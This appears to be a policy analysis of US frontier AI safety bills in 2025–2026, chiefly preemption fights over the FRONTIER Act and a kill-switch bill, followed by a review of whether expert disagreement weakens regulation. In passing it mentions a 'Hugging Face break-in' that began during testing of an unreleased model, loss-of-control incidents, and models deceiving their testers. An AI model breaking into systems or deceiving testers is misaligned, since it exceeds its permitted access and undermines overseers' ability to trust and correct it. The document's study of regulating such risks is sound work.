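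Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, and then abandoned the deal. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once defeat was certain. The vote also did not show what senators wanted instead. Blackburn was defending a Tennessee law against copying singers' voices, and a senator could share that concern without having any view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

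### The White House acts without Congress

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to pass preemption of state AI laws, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks.

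The order didn't repeal any state law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that no president could. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes another attempt to override state law in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement. According to the draft, federal rules already override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

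The administration still got results without winning in court. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a milder one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. The lawsuits may have had little effect, since businesses had been attacking the law for two years and the legislature had already postponed it. The evidence of White House influence is stronger in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia's bill on safety plans passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

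On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June it was working with Blackburn on a package that combined preemption with protections for children and artists, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Her office denied that the package meant blanket preemption. The protections offered something to the groups that had defeated the moratorium, but would do nothing about catastrophic risk.

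### The bargain of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Bullock reports that Trahan agreed to join because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 with hacking abilities beyond those of any earlier system. She accepted broad preemption, and Obernolte accepted federal duties for AI companies.

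On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. It required safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. In return, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" AI model development for three years. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preempting state laws before the draft appeared, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

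The draft drew objections from opposite directions. The House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, and the consumer group Public Citizen called it "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge many kinds of state law in court. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

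Bullock made the most careful case against the draft. He considered its safety rules the best any federal bill had offered, but thought the draft as a whole would do more harm than good. His reason was the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing federal preemption law uses. In comparable cases, courts have looked at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. When California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, for example, the Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

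He also thought doing nothing was dangerous. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials had no law designed for such cases, and Anthropic had no procedure for contesting the decision. People could want Congress to write rules for the next case whether they think the government overreacted or reacted too late.

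### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety parts of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
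|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; register with the government; have a yearly outside audit of whether it follows the plan |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a federally licensed organisation assess at least every six months whether the plan is good enough |

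Several of these rules are tougher than the states'. A loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so a company would probably have to report something like the Hugging Face break-in, which California's SB 53 might not cover. Fines reach $1 million a day for each violation. A large developer that went 30 days without a safety plan could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

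The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, if deliberate, up to ten years in prison. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so the clause would also protect companies from improvised measures.

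The bill also has weaknesses. The government could raise the thresholds but never lower them, so better training methods could produce dangerous models that the law didn't cover. Emergency orders would apply to modified copies of a model, but they would not bind an outsider who had downloaded the weights and was acting alone.

The standard for the very large developers is also debatable. Their precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, the co-founder of Public First, also heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he objects that companies eager to release a model would weigh the benefits and risks themselves. The licensed assessors would check the result but could not block a release. They would have to refer an imminent danger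 to the Secretary within 72 hours.

### The three-year limit disappears

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it has no expiry date and would last until Congress changed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia was still attacking a three-year limit in the bill at a panel on 1 December. His complaint that "three years is a lifetime in AI" applies more strongly to a permanent clause.

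States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws they had in mind. States would keep their laws on child protection, businesses that use AI, and their own AI purchases. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because it falls outside the preempted subjects. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies under the federal law.

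The bill's preemption clause reaches further than those three state laws. The bill's duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations, but the clause refers to "an AI model" and to anyone who builds one. A state might therefore be unable to require a safety plan for a smaller model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even though federal law would impose no requirements on that model either. A court could narrow the clause based on the word "frontier" in its headings, but it would be safer for Congress to add the word to the text.

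Preemption would also begin at once, before the federal duties took effect. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California's safety-plan rule would lapse that day, but large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a plan under federal law. The federal channel for incident reports might not open until late August 2027. Very large developers might wait even longer for their assessments, because the government would first have to write rules and license the assessors. Carson raised this problem in July, and so did AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI. AVERI proposes keeping state laws in force until their replacements are ready, which would require little of companies beyond a few months of preparing for both sets of rules.

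### Trahan's change to a floor

On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a new outline of the bill with floor preemption, which would let stronger state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wants audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

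The change takes away most of what Obernolte had gained from the deal, in which he accepted audits and emergency orders in exchange for a single set of rules on frontier safety. With only a federal floor, companies would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state laws. Trahan would give up little, because Democrats will control the House in January and no longer need a Republican co-author to bring a bill to a vote there.

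Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that companies want "a harmonized national approach". CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on the assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 in 2025, so it is very weak evidence of the cost of three frontier safety laws.

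### One audit rule under two kinds of preemption

Illinois's current audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, as the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits would. The state legislature could go further and require auditors of every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to judge whether the developer's plan is good enough.

Suppose a company called Delta has had $2 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on AI over three years, with $1 billion of the revenue coming in the last year. Delta would be "large" but not "very large" under the federal bill, which would therefore require only the check on whether Delta follows its plan.

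| | Full preemption (bill as introduced) | Floor preemption (Trahan's outline) |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's stricter rule | Void | Remains in force |
| Delta's duty in Illinois | An audit of whether it follows its plan | The same audit, plus a judgement of whether the plan is good enough |
| Delta's duty in a state without an audit law | An audit of whether it follows its plan | The same |

If an Illinois auditor found Delta's plan inadequate, Delta would probably improve it for the whole country, because it sells the same model everywhere. Supporters of a floor see this as an advantage, because one state can respond to a new danger while Congress is deadlocked. The industry objects that Illinois legislators would be writing rules for customers in Texas. Under the June draft, Illinois would have had to wait three years to enforce its stricter rule.

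A federal floor also requires someone to decide whether state or federal law is stronger, and observers have asked who that would be under Trahan's outline. A second hypothetical company might have had $600 million in revenue last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois's existing law requires such a company to have an audit, but the federal bill wouldn't. However, the federal rules for auditors may turn out stricter than Illinois's. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might strike down the Illinois law, while one who compared them company by company would keep it for this firm.

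A rule that is stronger on paper may achieve less. Bullock argues that Illinois lacks the staff and authority to write detailed audit standards, and that auditors paid by the companies will compete by being lenient. He would prefer that a federal agency license the auditors. That is a good argument for federal audits, but a federal law that set only minimum standards would allow those too.

### A shutdown bill and a voluntary accord

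On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after an incident such as a loss of control. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* says unintended conduct by an AI system would also count as such an incident if it killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage.

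The bill's sponsors acted two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) explains that the bill applies to systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill also covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so it might not apply to a newly trained model in the period when its developer knows least about it.

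The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make orders from the Commerce Department the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section of the act. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order on that basis.

Trump preferred voluntary promises to legislation. On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It may help supporters of a law in Congress, because companies that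 have accepted outside auditors would struggle to argue that audits are unworkable. It may also help politicians who trust companies to police themselves, since they can now say that a law is unnecessary.

### What is holding up a law?

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. So Trahan's floor makes her bill easier to pass in the House but probably harder to turn into law. Some Republicans might accept the floor, since Republican officials like Fiefia also dislike federal preemption.

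Democrats also have internal rivalries. Incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post in November, would reject a federal ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, but he wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many other proposals, including one from Representative Ro Khanna to prohibit self-improving models until safeguards exist. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

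Division among experts explains little of Congress's failure to pass a frontier AI safety law. Bullock wrote in his article on the June draft that most of the safety community would support it or stay neutral if it clearly preempted only the three frontier safety laws. The July bill moved a long way towards that, and he called it the best AI safety bill "ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nathan Calvin of Encode and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, also praised the bill there. Trahan's staff naturally chose friendly quotations, mostly from policy specialists rather than AI researchers. Several of the draft's critics nevertheless came to support the bill, but it was still waiting for a committee vote in September, according to LegiScan's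 *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Companies would still have wanted a single set of rules, and states would still have wanted to keep their powers, even if every AI researcher had agreed in June that frontier models needed binding rules. Federalism and the industry's demand for preemption are hard to separate as causes, because Congress could impose the same federal duties without overriding state law. The bills contain preemption clauses because Republicans and companies want something in return for those duties. The next most important cause is party control. Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026, and the White House resisted strict requirements.

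The researchers' dispute matters mostly indirectly. Some Democrats want audits and others want a ban on superintelligence, much as the safety camp disagrees over whether to slow AI or stop it. This split leaves Democratic leaders with several bills to choose from. Doubts about the danger also make it easier for the White House to defend its resistance. But the administration began reviewing frontier models in 2026 because of what Mythos could do, even though researchers were as divided as before.

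## Does disagreement among experts weaken regulation?

Disagreement among experts makes a law easier to resist, but there is little evidence that it often decides whether the law passes. Political scientists have plausible explanations of how it could. The historical cases cited as evidence are less convincing, because other forces also affected each result. In experiments, hearing that scientists agree changes people's beliefs about scientists much more than it changes their support for a policy.

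The worry that division weakens regulation draws heavily on what *The role of expertise in governance processes* calls the linear model of policymaking. In this model, scientists settle the facts, which ends the political argument, and politicians then pass a suitable law. If scientists disagreed, politicians would have nothing to act on. But legislators also have to decide who pays for a rule and who enforces it, and scientists can't make those decisions for them.

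### How division could matter

The political scientist Peter Haas argues that officials seek expert advice when they face a problem they don't understand, often after a shock. His influential article, *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), opened a journal issue on the subject. In it, he argues that experts have the most influence when they form an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim.

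AI researchers as a whole don't fit this definition, because they disagree about both causes and policy. The safety camp comes closer, but other experts reject its beliefs about causes, so officials can't treat its views as those of the whole field.

Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, political considerations tend to settle an issue more than technical ones do. Officials who have already chosen a policy can look for experts to legitimise it, then blame those experts if it fails. Such experts are easy to find in a divided field, because some eminent researcher will support almost any position. Officials may also use scientific information to justify a policy of "wait and watch", which leaves the hard decision to somebody else. They can do this even when experts agree, but a dispute gives them a more respectable reason to wait.

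Uncertainty can also make officials more willing to act. If Haas is right that officials seek advice after shocks, an event like the Hugging Face break-in should increase the influence of whichever experts have a proposal ready, even if their colleagues disagree with it.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, worry more about reputation, warning that if AI researchers quarrel in public, policymakers may start treating them as a series of interest groups. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI while writing the paper. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they respond to evidence. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, while an interest group would carry on lobbying. A legislator would struggle to apply this test to AI researchers, who often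 disagree about what would count as such evidence.

Disagreement among experts might also weaken regulation through public opinion. Voters who hear famous scientists contradict each other may conclude that nobody knows enough to justify a new law, and legislators may then feel less pressure to pass one.

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith assume instead that experts often take part in politics rather than advising from outside it. IPPA's *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* summarises their theory, in which officials, companies, campaigners, journalists and scholars form coalitions around shared beliefs about policy. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) add that people filter new information through those beliefs and tend to think their opponents more powerful and more malicious than they are, a tendency called the "devil shift". The camps' accusations that their opponents are running a cartel or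 fronting for lobbyists at least partly reflect this tendency. If the theory is right, division doesn't weaken regulation by itself, because each coalition has its own experts and the result depends largely on which coalition is stronger.

Scientists can sometimes broker a compromise between coalitions, but i2Insights' *When are scientists neutral experts or strategic policy makers?* argues that this requires a fairly mild conflict. In an extreme one, scientists may openly join a side, and politicians may "cherry-pick" results that suit them. Within a year, California saw an extreme conflict in the fight over SB 1047 and then a milder one around the experts' report that followed the veto. The researchers' beliefs had hardly changed in between, so the severity of a conflict may depend as much on what legislators propose as on what experts think.

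These theories are better at explaining past decisions than at predicting new ones. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on epistemic communities looks narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Cases chosen because experts visibly influenced them show little about how often experts have influence. Haas acknowledges that earlier studies found scientists had, at best, a slight and temporary influence on American policy. He also notes that governments often react differently to the same expert evidence, as the United States and Britain did with the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. Sabatier's theory is about changes over a decade or more, so three years of AI bills is too short a period to test it properly.

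### Three histories

Stix and Maas want researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones to cooperate on policy. They say openly that their proposal assumes a united community has much more influence than a divided one. Their evidence for this comes mainly from three earlier technologies.

Stix and Maas use nanotechnology as an example of harmful division. In December 2003 a chemistry magazine published an exchange between Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of machines that build things atom by atom, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who thought such machines were impossible. Smalley accused Drexler and his allies of scaring children. Stix and Maas think the quarrel reduced the field to a caricature and wasted a chance to get politicians interested in developing the technology responsibly.

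Stix and Maas claim only that division "may have contributed" to the field's weak influence, and even that is hard to confirm. They don't name a safety rule that it prevented. Politicians still supported nanotechnology during the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research in the same week that their debate was published. Drexler and Smalley were also arguing about whether a future machine was possible, which had little to do with regulators' more immediate problem of whether tiny particles were toxic.

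Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is a better example of successful cooperation. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for different kinds of experiment. Stix and Maas say the participants' openness informed the public and policymakers. One of their sources for this is a retrospective by Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise the conference and so were not neutral judges of it.

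James Watson and some other prominent biologists objected to the restrictions agreed at Asilomar. The agreement had practical force mainly because the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical science, issued guidelines based on the conference in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. No public funder has that power over frontier AI, because companies pay for the models themselves. The guidelines were not law, and Congress passed none of the several recombinant DNA bills it considered in 1977, after many biologists lobbied against legislation. The biologists' cooperation in producing safety rules also helped them avoid a statute.

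The last history concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. Many scientists opposed them because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Stix and Maas describe a community that kept a high level of consensus on concrete goals, won over key officials and built links with Soviet scientists, preparing the way for the ABM Treaty of 1972. Adler (1992), one of their main sources, also gives these experts a key role in *The emergence of cooperation*, but describes them as "an aggregation of several factions" with common ground against their rivals.

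The American officials who shaped the treaty were also divided. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) reports that Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy David Packard wanted twelve ABM sites because they thought American technology would outclass anything the Soviets could build. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, wanted to ban ABMs altogether. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over money for the first two sites, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for many more, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low number.

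The treaty allowed each country two sites. Rogers and Smith could support it as a lasting restraint on a dangerous technology, while Laird and Packard saw it as a way to hold the Soviets back until American technology and politics were ready for a larger system. Their disagreement didn't prevent the treaty, and opposition in Congress did much to bring it about.

Public protest probably contributed to that opposition. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) summarises his research on several protest movements, including the late-1960s movement against ABMs. He found that protest could force arms control onto the agenda but had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. Scientists may have given the protesters and senators their best arguments, so their influence is hard to separate from that of protest. Both kinds of influence are also possible when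 people inside the government disagree a good deal.

### What people hear about experts

Psychologists have studied how expert agreement affects public opinion mostly by looking at climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden and colleagues (2015) studied 1,104 Americans and told some of them how many climate scientists think people are causing climate change. Those who raised their estimate of scientific agreement also tended to become more worried, and worried people were more likely to support public action.

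A much larger experiment found a weaker link with support for policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues gave similar messages to 10,527 people. The basic message corrected misperceptions of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a substantial effect. It strengthened beliefs about climate change by no more than 0.10 standard deviations and worry by 0.05, and it didn't directly raise support for public action.

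*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in the United States that varied how many scientists supposedly agreed. Even a modest amount of dissent reduced support for environmental regulation. Someone who wants to stop a law may therefore need only a few credible dissenters.

Applying these results to AI is risky. AI researchers have no consensus about catastrophe for campaigners to report, as climate campaigners do. Many people also had firm opinions on climate change before the experiments, so news about AI experts might have a larger effect. No one seems to have published an experiment that tests whether telling people that AI researchers agree or disagree changes their support for a safety law.

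The closest experiments on AI test the ethics camp's charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made the same charge in 2023. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite the texts in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

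The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed people's average ratings compared with the control group. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some effects by chance, so they corrected for this.

| Rating | First experiment to measure it | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
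| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously but didn't consistently make them take present harms less seriously. The drop of 0.42, which critics of extinction talk would expect, disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

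These experiments are good evidence of what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines. But a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, while a legislative committee has a fixed number of hearings to divide among issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether extinction talk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. That is hard to test from trends alone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT first increased investment in AI, which then led to more concern about extinction. If so, investment and concern would have risen together even if the concern had attracted no money.

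### Why disagreement can improve a law

Critics find mistakes in a bill that its supporters missed or would rather ignore. Some criticisms of SB 1047 were wrong, but with less opposition, the original draft might have passed unchanged.

Rival experts can also make regulatory capture harder. If legislators rely on one group of advisers, a company only has to win over that group. A second group has a reason to point out the first group's financial ties or ask why a rule exempts a particular firm. This matters in AI because many leading researchers work for the companies that a law would regulate. Haas, writing about expert communities in general, reports a related worry that handing decisions to a small elite shuts out the public and neglects what other disciplines know.

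But companies can also exploit disagreement. American tobacco companies spent decades paying for research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and the appearance of a dispute helped them delay regulation. Legislators can at least ask whether dissenting researchers held their views before any company paid them.

Experts who agree may also be wrong. Haas stresses that the knowledge epistemic communities supply is shared but not necessarily true. He cites Stephen Van Evera, who argued that a widespread faith in attack among European soldiers and statesmen helped cause the First World War. Agreement also doesn't always favour regulation. Haas writes that in the case of international commodity agreements, new research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed.

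If officials hide disagreement or doubt, they may lose public trust later. During the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, British ministers assured people for years that beef was safe. Their scientific advisers had called the risk to people remote but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The public inquiry under Lord Phillips found that people felt betrayed and had less confidence in official statements about risk. AI researchers would similarly risk their credibility if they declared a consensus that the probability of extinction is high or that it is low.

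### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas recommend incompletely theorised agreements to researchers, in which people support a concrete measure without settling their disagreement about the reasons for it. The idea comes from constitutional law and suits cases where the underlying dispute looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. Their historical example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the ABM Treaty also fits the description.

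Whistleblower protection shows how such an agreement might work for AI, because the camps could support it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A bill could forbid AI companies to punish employees who report serious dangers to a regulator. The safety camp could support it because insiders may be the only people who see a model deceive its testers, and the ethics camp because employees sometimes know that a product discriminates before the public does. Defenders of open weights could support it because it would restrict no releases and would make closed laboratories less secretive. Even an accelerationist might accept it as much less burdensome than licensing.

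The drafters will have difficulty defining "serious dangers". If they include only catastrophic risks, an engineer who discovers that hiring software rejects disabled applicants gets no protection for reporting it, and the ethics camp has helped to pass a law that does little for its own cause. California's SB 53 is largely limited in this way. If the drafters include every kind of harm, companies will complain that they can't tell which reports the law covers. Protecting reports of catastrophic danger and of any breach of existing law would give both camps something and leave less room for argument about the definition.

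Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement reached by their method may break without warning, because nobody has worked out the conditions on which it depends. Officials who wanted to keep the option of building ABMs had insisted that the ABM Treaty include a right of withdrawal. In December 2001 President George W. Bush used it so that the United States could build missile defences. By then the treaty had lasted almost thirty years, longer than many agreements that were more fully reasoned.

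An early compromise can also stop people from finding a better policy. Researchers who settle for audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan may stop discussing who should decide whether the plan is good enough. A badly drafted agreement may also contain only a vague principle. Almost everyone can support "independent audits" if the agreement doesn't say what the auditors will check or whether they can block a release. Stix and Maas therefore want such agreements to name specific measures.

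Stix and Maas were writing about two groups who both wanted AI policy but differed over its focus. Their proposal should work less well between people who want some rules and people who want none, because doing nothing already gives opponents of rules most of what they want. The proposal also assumes that the problem is urgent, as Stix and Maas acknowledge, and accelerationists would dispute that.

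### Predictions and outcomes

The table compares these explanations with what happened to the AI bills. A match is only weak evidence for an explanation, because several explanations predict the same outcome and party politics or lobbying could also have produced it. The explanation based on public confidence is the clearest mismatch, although support for regulation might have been even higher without the researchers' quarrels.

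| How division might matter | What one would expect | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials choose their experts | Both sides cite eminent researchers for opposite positions | Opponents of SB 1047 cited Li, while Hinton and Bengio backed it | Good, but it doesn't show that the experts changed any votes |
| Cover for delay | Officials cite expert disagreement and postpone a law | Two members of Congress did so over SB 1047, but Newsom's veto message didn't, and he signed SB 53 a year later | Partial |
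| Experts become one more interest group | Party and industry decide, whatever researchers say | The federal bills stalled mainly over preemption | Good, but agreement among experts might not have changed this |
| Lower public confidence | Public support for regulation is weak | About six in ten Americans told Pew they worried more about too little regulation than too much | Poor |
| Dissent improves drafting | Criticised bills become clearer and easier to pass | SB 1047 became clearer but met a veto, and SB 53 passed with fewer duties | Partial |
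| Agreement without shared reasons | Laws contain measures that rival camps can accept | California, New York and Illinois required safety plans and incident reports | Good |
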